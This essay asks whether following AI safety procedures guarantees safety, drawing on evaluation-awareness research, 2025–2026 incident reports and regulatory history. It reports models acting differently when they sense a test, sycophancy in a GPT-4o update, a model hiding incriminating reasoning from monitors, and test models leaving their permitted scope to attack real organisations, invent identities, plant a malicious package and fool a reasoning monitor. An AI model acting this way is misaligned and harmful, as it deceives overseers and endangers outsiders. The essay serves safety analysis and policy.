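In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a measure becomes less reliable once people know that others are using it to judge them, an observation now known as Goodhart's law. For example, teachers judged by exam results have a reason to teach whatever is in the exam, so the results can rise faster than the pupils' understanding. Goodhart's law concerns measures that fail because someone responds to them, unlike the lifeboat rule of 1894, which failed because ships grew.

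Volkswagen engineers wrote software to detect when a diesel car was undergoing an emissions test and change how the car ran until the test was over. The US Environmental Protection Agency learned of the deception in 2015. A tester could have followed the official procedure perfectly and measured the car's emissions accurately during the test, but the result would have been a poor guide to its emissions on the road.

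An AI developer could cheat in the same way, but *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* also warns that a model can adapt to tests without anyone telling it to. The article overstates this by describing models as improving immediately as evaluators test them, because a model's weights normally stay fixed during a test. Adaptation usually happens between tests, when developers train new versions on similar tasks or keep the versions that score best. It still doesn't require a dishonest engineer, so investigators looking for one could find nothing wrong.

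A model can behave differently in a test only if it can recognise one. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. The simplest measure of it is how often a model's output mentions that it may be in a test. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that the model, which Anthropic released in September 2025, challenged the testers or refused to answer about 13% of the time, much more often than its predecessors. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicion of a test more often than any other recent Claude model.

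A model that doesn't mention a test may still have recognised it, so researchers also look for signs of recognition in its internal activity. hugobowne's summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, in *Evaluation Awareness*, reports such signs in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found an internal distinction between tests and real use in all six openly available models it examined.

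The third method is to ask models directly whether a transcript comes from a test. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues did this with 12 models, using 413 test transcripts and 333 real ones, and the AUROC scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Within each of the three companies' model families, the newest model scored highest. These scores measure how well a model can tell tests from real use when asked, but a model may never consider the question unprompted. The 13%, the 29% and the 0.89 therefore measure different things and do not show a trend.

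*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable. A good procedure would record this as a missing result, but one that only requires the developer to commission an outside evaluation might count it as done.

### From recognition to behaviour

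A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily behave differently because of it. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites research that compared how models comply with requests when they do and don't appear to be under observation, and found a gap above 1% in only five of 25 models. It also cites a 2026 study in which models' openly stated awareness of being tested had limited effect on their behaviour.

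More worryingly, when Anthropic's researchers suppressed internal activity associated with fake or suspicious content, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned tests much less and in some cases misbehaved more. But Transformer reports that the model still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so awareness of being tested accounted for only part of the improvement. Anthropic suspected that recognising a test reminds the model of its ethical principles, which would be a fairly innocent explanation. According to Fortune's *'I think you're testing me'* (2025), Apollo Research also tested the model and said it could not rule out that awareness partly explained the low rates of deception.

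A model may behave well in a test because something in the test reminds it of its principles. That explanation is reassuring about the model's motives, but if ordinary work contains no such reminder, testers will still overestimate how well the model behaves after release. An experiment that suppresses part of the model's internal activity can't measure the size of that error, because people will use the model without the suppression.

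A model's awareness that it is being tested can also make the results too pessimistic. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues note that a model may behave badly because it has worked out that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. This explanation is reassuring only if the model is right that it is in a simulation. In four incidents in 2026, Anthropic told models that they were in a simulation when a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet.

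The important figure for the Bayesian calculation is the share of dangerous models that pass because they recognise the test. If just over half did so, a test that would otherwise miss 10% of dangerous models would miss 60%, and the chance that a passing model is dangerous would rise from 1.2% to 6.6%. The published rates measure how often particular models recognise tests, and most of those models are probably not dangerous in the relevant sense, so the rates don't give this share.

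### Better tests and wider margins

Developers can address many of these problems well, for example by making tests more like real work. OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra through a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks from its staff's use of its coding tool, and the model received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. Realistic tasks make the sample more representative and give the model fewer clues that it is being tested. Comparing two models also takes far fewer trials than proving that failures almost never happen. The result supports the claim that Astra is safer than its predecessor, but it is little evidence of whether either model is safe enough.

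Comparing test results between models can mislead if the newer model is better at recognising tests. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic put its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain them. Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. Much of that drop is probably a real improvement, but Mythos 5.2 also suspected tests unusually often, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real settings harder to predict.

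Outside testers help because they have less interest in the model passing and may think of tasks that the developer overlooked. The UK AI Security Institute, METR and Frontier Design tested the model behind Fable and Mythos 5.2. Using several measures also helps, provided that nobody averages them into one score. A model that is excellent at refusing chemistry questions but poor at staying within its permissions could have a respectable average. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* recommends keeping such measures separate and giving tests expiry dates, since even a good test becomes less useful over time.

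The most direct way to guard against underestimating a model's ability is to leave a wide safety margin. If a model becomes dangerous when it can complete 50% of the steps in some task, the developer can add safeguards when it reaches 25%. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies took a related precaution in 2025, adding safeguards to new models because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Under a rule that required proof of danger, the same inconclusive results would have counted as a pass.

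A result just below a safety threshold is weak evidence that the threshold hasn't been crossed, as a recent dispute shows. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that doubles the pace of its research progress. METR's central estimate of the speed-up was 1.88, with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28, and 32 of 100 repeated fits reached 2 or more. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi argued that Anthropic therefore could not be confident that the threshold was still uncrossed, although the estimate was for a somewhat more advanced internal model. The day after releasing Mythos 5.2, Anthropic said it had met the threshold on the basis of expected progress. A rule that counted a threshold as crossed once the top of the interval reached it would have avoided the argument about the central estimate.

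Safety margins help less against odd behaviour than against growing ability. An engineer can test a bridge with twice the traffic it will carry and then trust it with ordinary traffic, because more weight means more stress. Littlewood and Strigini explain that software usually has no such scale, because it tends to fail on particular combinations of inputs rather than under excessive load. A model that resists a thousand elaborate attacks may still fail on a plain request in an unusual format, and no one knows how to test it at twice the difficulty of real use.

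### Why extra tests share blind spots

It is tempting to solve the problem by adding more tests. If three tests each miss 10% of dangerous models and their errors are independent, only one dangerous model in 1,000 will pass all three. But suppose that 5% of dangerous models fool every test for the same reason, such as recognising simulated scenarios. If a share *c* of dangerous models fools every test, and each test independently misses a share *m* of the others, the share that passes *k* tests is:

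*c* + (1 − *c*)*m*ᵏ

With *c* at 5% and *m* at about 5.3%, each test alone misses 10% of dangerous models. Two tests together miss about 5.3%, three miss just over 5.0%, and a hundred would miss 5%. If one model in ten is dangerous before testing and only models that pass all three tests are released, about 0.65% of released models will be dangerous. If the tests' errors were independent, the figure would be 0.013%, about 50 times lower.

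Extra tests also block more safe models. If each test wrongly fails 5% of safe models, independently of the others, three tests will block about 14% of them. Once the only dangerous models left are those that pass every test of this kind, adding another blocks more safe models and catches almost no dangerous ones.

Software engineers encountered the same problem when they tried to build very reliable systems by having separate teams write versions of a program and letting the versions vote. They hoped the other versions would outvote one team's mistake. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, which Butler and Finelli describe, 27 versions of a program each processed a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Littlewood and Strigini give one reason: some inputs are harder than others, so even teams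 working separately tend to make mistakes on the same ones.

Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Modelling software design diversity*, find clear evidence that using multiple versions can be expected to deliver some increase in reliability over a single version. But engineers can't reliably calculate the joint failure rate by multiplying the separate failure rates, because that assumes the versions fail independently. Ordinary testing may not reveal that the assumption is wrong. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, independence would imply a joint failure about once in ten billion hours, while the true rate is once in ten million. Testers could run the system for 100 years, most likely see no joint failures and wrongly conclude that the versions were independent.

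AI evaluations share many weaknesses. Different organisations may use similar simulated offices and invented companies, rely on the same language model to grade the answers, or copy one another's best-known tasks. Three reports from three organisations could then provide little more evidence than one. A regulator deciding how much weight to give a second test should ask what would make the first one wrong, and whether it would also make the second one wrong.

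Using checks that work in different ways is more useful than repeating one good test. Training a model further before testing it for dangerous abilities can bring out skills that clever prompting misses. Examining its internal activity may reveal a suspicion of being tested that its written answers don't show. Another check is to read the step-by-step reasoning that many models write before answering, but OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra has more control over that reasoning than its predecessor and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. If a model can keep such information out of both its answers and its written reasoning, a monitor that reads the reasoning will miss the same problems as a test that grades the answers.

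## What happened when procedures were followed

Since 2025, AI developers and a UK government body have described several failures involving real models in enough detail to tell which procedure applied and roughly whether people followed it. Cases of broken rules or missing safeguards are much less useful for judging whether compliance guarantees safety. For example, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automated filters that block dangerous requests.

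| Case | Procedure | Did people follow it? | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | OpenAI's review before release | Yes, by OpenAI's account | Several days of replies that encouraged bad ideas; number of people hurt unknown |
| UK AI Security Institute's hacking tests, July 2026 | Tests with open internet access and filters off | Mostly, though some prompts contained mistakes | Attempts to deceive real people; no lasting harm found |
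| Anthropic's hacking tests, January to July 2026 | Tests in a sealed simulation, plus separate audits of behaviour | Unclear for the seal, yes for the audits | Break-ins at real organisations |
| Anthropic's risk report, August 2026 | Published risk assessment with outside review | Yes for the visible steps, unclear for the wording | None known |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI's internal alignment tests | Yes | None, because OpenAI shelved the model |

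These cases are evidence of how a procedure can fail when people carry it out. They don't refute a guarantee against catastrophe, because none of them caused harm on the scale that frontier AI laws address.

### A favourable review of a bad update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, and encouraged their anger and impulsive decisions.

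OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the review conducted before the update. Staff ran automated tests of skills such as mathematics and coding, and the results generally looked good. Experts talked to the model, and safety tests mainly checked whether it would help malicious users. Finally, a small number of ChatGPT users tried the update, and OpenAI compared their reactions with reactions to the old version. The trial users seemed to like the update, and OpenAI does not mention skipping any steps.

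No test in the review measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published guidelines for its models already discouraged it and staff had discussed the risk for some time. Some of the experts said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers, as the process allowed.

The trial users' approval was weaker evidence than it seemed. The update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which tend to favour agreeable answers. OpenAI then judged the result partly by whether users liked it, and a model that had learned to please people would do well on that test.

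OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts an exchange in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and ChatGPT celebrated the user's hunger. Someone with a real eating disorder could have received the same reply, but OpenAI's account doesn't estimate how many people the update hurt.

OpenAI noticed the problem within two days of completing the release. It changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It also added tests for sycophancy and promised to block future releases over problems such as deception, even when the measurements look good.

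### When the safety test is the danger

Testers find out whether a model can break into computers by having it try, typically in a capture-the-flag exercise where it must retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network. They usually turn off the filters that block hacking, since these would hide the ability they want to measure. The safety procedure therefore involves running a model capable of hacking without its normal restraints, and everyone outside the test depends on the testers to contain it.

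The clearest example of a standard procedure creating a danger comes from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 attempts by seven models at one challenge. UK AISI deliberately gave the models open internet access so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a human attacker. In ten attempts, a model acted against real people or organisations. Nine of the ten were by Claude Mythos 5, which made 43 of the 122 attempts, and the other was by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

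In the worst attempt, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the model edited its earlier posts to look harmless. UK AISI discovered this on 28 July 2026, after its security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI stopped the tests within about an hour.

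In some attempts, a mistake in the instructions made the challenge appear unsolvable without leaving the permitted area. But models also left the area in attempts where they had what they needed to solve the challenge properly. The open internet access and the disabled filters were intentional and standard. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that internet access was normal in the institute's hacking tests at the time and no longer is.

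UK AISI had judged the risk of open access acceptable for earlier, weaker models and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. The procedure became outdated, as the *Titanic*'s lifeboat rule had, but much faster. The institute also had not told the models to leave real people alone, because it had not been clear that safety-trained models needed that instruction.

UK AISI found no resulting real-world harm, largely because people were careful. A maintainer rejected the code, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it in an isolated environment. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) concludes that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected. The models' statements are a poor substitute for containment. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi,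 Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulation and found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in cases where it said, when asked directly, that the attack would harm real people.

Anthropic's own incidents are harder to classify. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that an outside company, Irregular, built the test environments. Anthropic told its models that they had no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, they did. The testers unknowingly broke the procedure if it required a sealed environment, but followed it if it required the environment Irregular supplied. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company had largely relied on the environment's settings alone and had needed a process for checking that the environment was sealed.

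The models did real damage:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It took login credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for software written in the Python language. Fifteen real systems installed it within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get into its database.
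- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it realised that the company was real.

A fourth incident, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, happened in January. Anthropic did not find any of the incidents until July or August, when it searched its records after OpenAI disclosed a similar one. The first two affected organisations it reached had not noticed the break-ins.

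Anthropic's pre-release audits of its models' behaviour are a clearer case of compliance. Anthropic reports that it audits every model, but that the audits did not warn it of misbehaviour this severe. It had never tried a hacking exercise that contained both signs that it was real and signs that it was simulated, and that could not be solved by permitted means. When it later built one, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. A fixed test might have produced a lower figure, because the automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour.

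The audits also included a warning that Anthropic discounted. The company had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with extra training in stopping when a task is impossible. The version without it scored slightly worse on alignment, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs, and employees found that version much more usable. Anthropic released it and now considers that choice a mistake. As OpenAI had with GPT-4o, Anthropic gave more weight to clear signs that people would like the product than to a faint sign of trouble.

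A monitor that reads a model's reasoning can also fail, as one did with Mythos 5. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the record of the PyPI attack, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. The model had repeatedly written that everything around it was simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. When researchers removed the written reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

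The OpenAI incident that prompted Anthropic's search may be the strongest evidence against relying on containment. By Anthropic's account, OpenAI's models escaped an isolated environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If that account is complete, the models escaped even though the testers had sealed the environment.

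### A risk report that was nearly right

A procedure can also fail by misleading the people who rely on it. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report discussed how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, which mattered because a doubling of the pace is a threshold in its safety policy. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the public version described AI as making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

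METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, also read a private version, in which Anthropic put its central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the main indicators. A reader of the public version could not have told whether the estimate was 1.3 or 1.97, and only 1.97 would suggest that the threshold might already have been crossed.

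METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An earlier review, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated R&D was very low.

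Anthropic had written the report, published it and let outsiders examine the private version. It is less clear whether the report's wording met every obligation, though Anthropic could invoke California's exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith, since its central estimate was below two.

By November, the evidence was stronger. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thought Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. But that evidence included newer models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training two of them between August and October, so the November findings can't show whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold when the August report came out.

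Outsiders can't easily check METR's judgment either. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other companies go faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public to trust METR on a question where Anthropic's own summary had left out something important.

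### A release that the tests stopped

Safety procedures sometimes stop a release. In September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it had permission to do.

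The decision fits OpenAI's promise after the GPT-4o episode to treat deception as a reason to block a release. It also shows that a company will sometimes accept the consequences of a bad test result, at least when it can release a better model soon afterwards. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

No one knows how much harm this prevented, because OpenAI would have had to release GPT-6.1 Astra to find out. The model might have done serious damage, or it might have caused no more trouble than its predecessors, in which case OpenAI was wrong to block it.

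### Why the cases don't give a failure rate

It would be useful to know how often a procedure fails when people follow it. Published cases can't provide that figure. Suppose that developers make *N* releases in full compliance, that a fraction *f* of them go wrong, and that the public hears about a fraction *s* of the failures. The expected number of published failures is:

*N* × *f* × *s*

If half of all failures become public, five published failures could come from 100 releases with a 10% failure rate or from 1,000 releases with a 1% failure rate. Outsiders don't know the number of releases, because many updates go out without an announcement. Even the companies don't know what share of failures becomes public. Anthropic's first search of its records missed the January incident, and its break-ins might have stayed hidden if OpenAI had not disclosed its own. The Indian Express' *UK's AI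 safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* names Meta, Google and Moonshot AI among the other companies that have disclosed undesired behaviour by AI agents. Companies that have disclosed nothing may have had no incidents or may not have looked for them.

UK AISI found unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 attempts, or about one in 12. Anthropic's first review found them in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. The second rate is nearly 2,000 times lower, but the two rates aren't a fair comparison of safety. UK AISI's covers a single hard challenge with internet access every time, while Anthropic's covers a wide variety of runs in which it thought a model might have been able to get online.

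The attempts weren't independent either, although the usual formulas for estimating a rate rely on independence. In UK AISI's test, one agent left public messages explaining how to reuse the accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them, so one failure made others more likely.

A single case can refute a claim of certainty. Since July 2026, nobody can claim that a model is sure not to harm outsiders during a standard hacking test, because the people Mythos 5 targeted were protected mainly by their own caution. To find out whether procedures make safe outcomes more likely, researchers need to compare firms that were required to follow a procedure with similar firms that were not.

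### Evidence from factories, food and steam

Researchers have made such comparisons in other industries. The best-known is Lori Bennear's *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007), which studied laws in 14 US states that required factories to write plans for reducing their use or release of toxic chemicals. The laws generally did not require factories to carry out the plans. Bennear used data on about 31,000 factories to compare those in the 14 states with those elsewhere, before and after the laws took effect.

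The method, called difference-in-differences, removes trends that affect all states. If releases fell by 35% in states with planning laws and by 10% in other states over the same years, the estimated effect of the laws would be roughly 25 percentage points. Bennear found that planning laws reduced toxic releases by about 30%, though the effect faded after around six years. Although the factories reported their own releases and states that passed such laws may have differed in other ways, the study is good evidence that merely requiring firms to plan can change what they do.

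Coglianese and Lazer's 2003 article helps explain why, although it offers a theory and case studies but doesn't estimate the size of an effect. Firms know their own operations better than regulators do, so making them look for hazards can uncover solutions regulators would not have thought of. Coglianese and Lazer expect this to work best when firms differ greatly and regulators find it hard to measure results, conditions that both apply to frontier AI.

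But a plan is more likely to change a firm's behaviour when the firm benefits from the change. A factory that discovers it is wasting solvent can save money by using less. OpenAI faced the opposite incentive with GPT-4o, because users in the trial liked the version that flattered them.

The US food-safety rules of 1996 made hazard plans compulsory and also set limits on salmonella, so the effect of the plans alone is hard to isolate. In government tests, the share of chicken carcasses with salmonella fell from 20% before the rules to around 10% by 2000. It then rose to about 16% by 2005, while the plans were still compulsory.

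Steam boilers are a close historical parallel to AI. After a series of deadly explosions, Congress passed a law in 1838 that required inspectors to certify steamboats' boilers, but it did not define what made a boiler safe. Judges appointed the inspectors, who often knew little about boilers and applied their own standards. An owner could therefore comply with the law and still have a boiler that was likely to burst.

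Congress passed a much more specific law in 1852. It listed acceptable boiler materials, required engineers to hold licences and made inspectors test boilers hydrostatically, by filling them with water under high pressure to see whether they held. Steamboats became safer, but the worst disaster came in 1865, when the *Sultana* exploded on the Mississippi with more than 2,400 people on board, killing over 1,700. It had a badly repaired boiler that did not meet the 1852 rules, so its loss was a failure of enforcement. Congress responded in 1871 by creating a single federal inspection service.

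Factories went through a similar process later. In 1905 a boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people. The state adopted detailed rules for boilers in 1907, and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers completed a national code in 1914. Explosions eventually became rare even as boilers ran at higher pressures. No one can say exactly how much of the decline the codes caused, because steel, welding and insurance inspections improved over the same period.

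These industries had three advantages that frontier AI has only in part.

Boilers exploded often enough for engineers to learn which designs failed, and factories reported their pollutant releases every year. AI developers also get frequent feedback on everyday problems, as OpenAI did within days of updating GPT-4o. They get almost none on catastrophes, because no AI catastrophe has happened. A procedure that did nothing to prevent an AI-assisted epidemic would have the same record so far as one that worked.

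Boiler technology was stable, so the 1914 boiler code could draw on decades of experience. A boiler built in 1910 worked on the same principles as one built in 1890. By contrast, UK AISI's decision to allow open internet access went out of date within a few generations of models.

Even the steamboat *Sultana* disaster killed only people on board or nearby, and the survivors could change the rules. Most AI incidents so far have been smaller. But a model that helped start an epidemic could kill people on every continent before anyone could learn from the accident.

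The studies therefore support the claim that following procedures makes common, measurable and limited harms less likely. They are much weaker evidence about rare disasters, which are the main reason for frontier AI laws.

### How a weak standard can lower safety

The firms in Bennear's study each control their own pollution, but AI products often pass through several companies, and a rule for one can change how another behaves. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, use an economic model to show that such a change can make a product less safe even when every company complies.

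The model has a regulator and two companies. A generalist builds a general-purpose AI system, and a specialist adapts it for a particular use, such as answering patients' questions. The regulator first sets a minimum level of safety for one or both companies. The companies agree how to share the revenue. The generalist then brings the system to a safety level β₀, and the specialist raises it to a final level β₁. In the simplest version, their profits are:

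Generalist: *δrβ*₁ − *c*₀*β*₀²

Specialist: (1 − *δ*)*rβ*₁ − *c*₁(*β*₁ − *β*₀)²

Here *r* is the revenue from each unit of safety, *δ* is the generalist's share of that revenue, and *c*₀ and *c*₁ determine each company's cost of safety work. Costs rise with the square of the work, so sharing the work between the two companies costs less than having one do it all.

Suppose that *r*, *c*₀ and *c*₁ all equal 1 and the companies split the revenue equally. With no regulation, the generalist brings safety to 0.25, the specialist raises it to 0.50, and each makes a profit of about 0.19. Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist's final product to reach 0.40, which is less than it reaches without regulation. The generalist can now skip safety work, knowing that the specialist must reach 0.40 anyway. The generalist's profit rises to 0.20. The specialist does all the work and its profit falls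 to 0.04, but that is still better than leaving the market. The final product's safety falls from 0.50 to 0.40.

| Minimum for generalist | Minimum for specialist | Final safety | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| None | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| None | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| None | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| None | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 |
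| 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In this example, a minimum for the specialist alone lowers safety if it falls between 0.375 and 0.50. A lower minimum has no effect, because the generalist earns more by doing its usual share. More generally, a standard lowers safety when it is below the level the companies would have reached without it and the generalist gains by leaving the specialist to meet it. Laufer and colleagues prove that such a standard exists however the companies divide the revenue, as long as each gets some of it. A standard at or above the unregulated level can't lower safety in this way.

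The last row of the table shows the opposite effect. When the regulator sets suitable minimums for both companies, safety doubles and both make more money. They could have agreed to do the same work without regulation, but once the generalist had done its part, the specialist would have profited by doing less than it had promised. Regulation lets the generalist rely on that promise. Laufer and colleagues prove that minimums slightly above what each company would have done voluntarily can always produce this kind of gain, again provided both share the revenue.

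In another simulation, one generalist and three specialist companies invested in performance as well as safety. Setting a minimum safety level for the specialists alone made two of the three products less safe and lowered the combined safety of all three. Setting one for the generalist alone made all three slightly safer. Regulating both kept that improvement and made the least safe product safer still.

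The model shows that a minimum safety standard can backfire, but it isn't evidence that any actual law has. In the model, safety is a single number that companies can measure and customers will pay for, but the victims of an epidemic may never have been customers. The model's minimum also applies to safety itself, whereas most frontier AI rules require plans and tests.

The laws in California, New York and Illinois impose duties on large developers, which are the generalists in the model, so they don't single out specialists. But they set no minimum safety level for those developers' AI models. If a separate rule required hospitals to bring their medical chatbots up to a modest standard, the combination could resemble the third row of the table. A developer might then spend less on making its model safe for medical use and leave the hospitals to make up the difference, even though both complied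 with every rule.

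## Judging the result: performance standards, safety cases and outside review

Regulators in other industries have set numerical limits on risk, required companies to argue that their products are safe, sent in outside experts, and withheld permission until the evidence satisfied them. Applied to AI, these methods could catch a developer that faithfully follows a poor plan, because they judge the finished model instead of checking which steps its developer took. But they all depend on someone being able to tell how safe a model is. For example, a rule that hospitals must bring their chatbots up to some level of safety works only if someone can measure that level.

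### A limit of one in a billion

Airliners have to meet one of the strictest numerical limits. Regulators in the United States and Europe expect any single failure that would destroy the aircraft to have an average chance of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. They worked this figure out from past accidents. Older records suggested about one serious accident per million flight hours, and the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of those. Regulators then assumed, somewhat arbitrarily, that an aircraft has about 100 ways to fail catastrophically, and gave each an equal share:

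10⁻⁶ × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

Engineers can often show that a design meets this limit because they know how often its parts fail. Suppose an aircraft will crash only if two pumps fail in the same hour, and bench tests show that each fails about once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing both is about one in ten billion per hour, a tenth of the limit. An inspector can check the bench tests and look for anything that could stop both pumps at once, such as a shared power supply.

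Testing can't establish such low failure rates for software, so aviation regulators accept evidence that the programmers followed a demanding development process instead of asking for a failure probability. So even aviation relies on procedure for the part of the aircraft that most resembles an AI model.

What would it take to apply a numerical limit to AI? Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, include one in an illustrative sketch. They call a model's risk unacceptable if it has a chance of one in ten million or more per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. For deliberate misuse of a biological weapon, a developer could estimate the yearly risk roughly as:

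*a* × *u* × (*s*₁ − *s*₀)

Here *a* is the number of serious attempts per year, *u* is the share of attempts in which people get the model's help despite its safeguards, and *s*₁ and *s*₀ are the chances of success with and without that help. Suppose there are ten attempts a year and one in ten gets the model's help. The increase in the chance of success from that help must then be less than one in ten million. Even if 1,000 volunteers tried a harmless version of the task with the model's help and all failed, the true success rate could still be 0.3%, which is 30,000 times that limit.

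The developer could try to make up the difference with better safeguards. With a success rate of 0.3%, the safeguards would have to stop all but about one in 300,000 attempts, even though the people making them can keep rephrasing their requests. The number of attempts is also uncertain, since there have been few biological attacks to count. This calculation covers only one route to disaster. Aviation regulators could guess that there were about 100 such routes, but nobody has a comparable list for a general-purpose model.

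A numerical limit could still help regulators identify models that clearly exceed it. If every reasonable estimate puts a model's risk above 1% a year, a regulator doesn't need a precise figure to know that the risk is far above a limit of one in ten million. The limit is much less useful for showing that a model is safe, which a guarantee requires.

### Certified homes that leaked

New Zealand's Building Act of 1991 replaced detailed instructions for builders with a code that stated how buildings must perform, although inspectors couldn't check that performance in advance. Builders could use an approved design or propose an alternative. According to the *Report of the Overview Group on the Weathertightness of Buildings* (Hunn, Bond and Kernohan, 2002), a council or private certifier could approve the alternative if it was "satisfied on reasonable grounds" that the building would perform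 as required.

From the mid-1990s, Mediterranean-style houses became popular in New Zealand. Layton's *Regulating the Building Industry* describes houses with no eaves and continuous outer cladding, often with no drainage gap behind it. New Zealand is wetter than the Mediterranean, and its heavy rain often comes with strong winds that drive water into cracks. The water stayed in the walls and rotted the timber frames, which after 1995 were often untreated. The accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers later estimated that 42,000 homes had failed and that repairing them would cost NZ$11.3 billion.

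Distressed owners asked Hunn and his colleagues how a nearly new house with a certificate of compliance could leak so badly. A leaking house doesn't comply with a requirement to keep damaging water out, so the certificate was wrong. When a house is finished, an inspector can check the drawings and cladding but not how the house will perform over ten winters, so the buyer gets only an official's prediction that it will comply.

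The performance standard wasn't the only cause. Mosley (2025), in *Weathertightness, Economic Loss, Equity and Remedies*, also blames the end of a training scheme for builders, a weaker standard for treating timber, and councils that issued certificates before completing their inspections. Hunn and colleagues considered the Act "fundamentally sound", and most of the people they interviewed didn't want the old rules back. Layton points out that the repair bill doesn't measure the cost of changing the law, because it leaves out the benefits of cheaper and more varied building. Converting the bill to 1991 prices alone cuts it to NZ$5.6 billion. Layton thinks the change could conceivably have done more good than harm.

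New Zealand kept performance-based rules but adopted a more conservative version in 2004, according to *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation*. This suggests officials blamed how they predicted and checked performance more than the idea of requiring a result. *Weathertight buildings and performance based regulation* similarly blames weak feedback and a failure to distinguish measurable risk from uncertainty about how the new system would work. AI regulators would face both problems, because they would often be judging a model with no long record of use, and its failures might depend on what an attacker tried months later.

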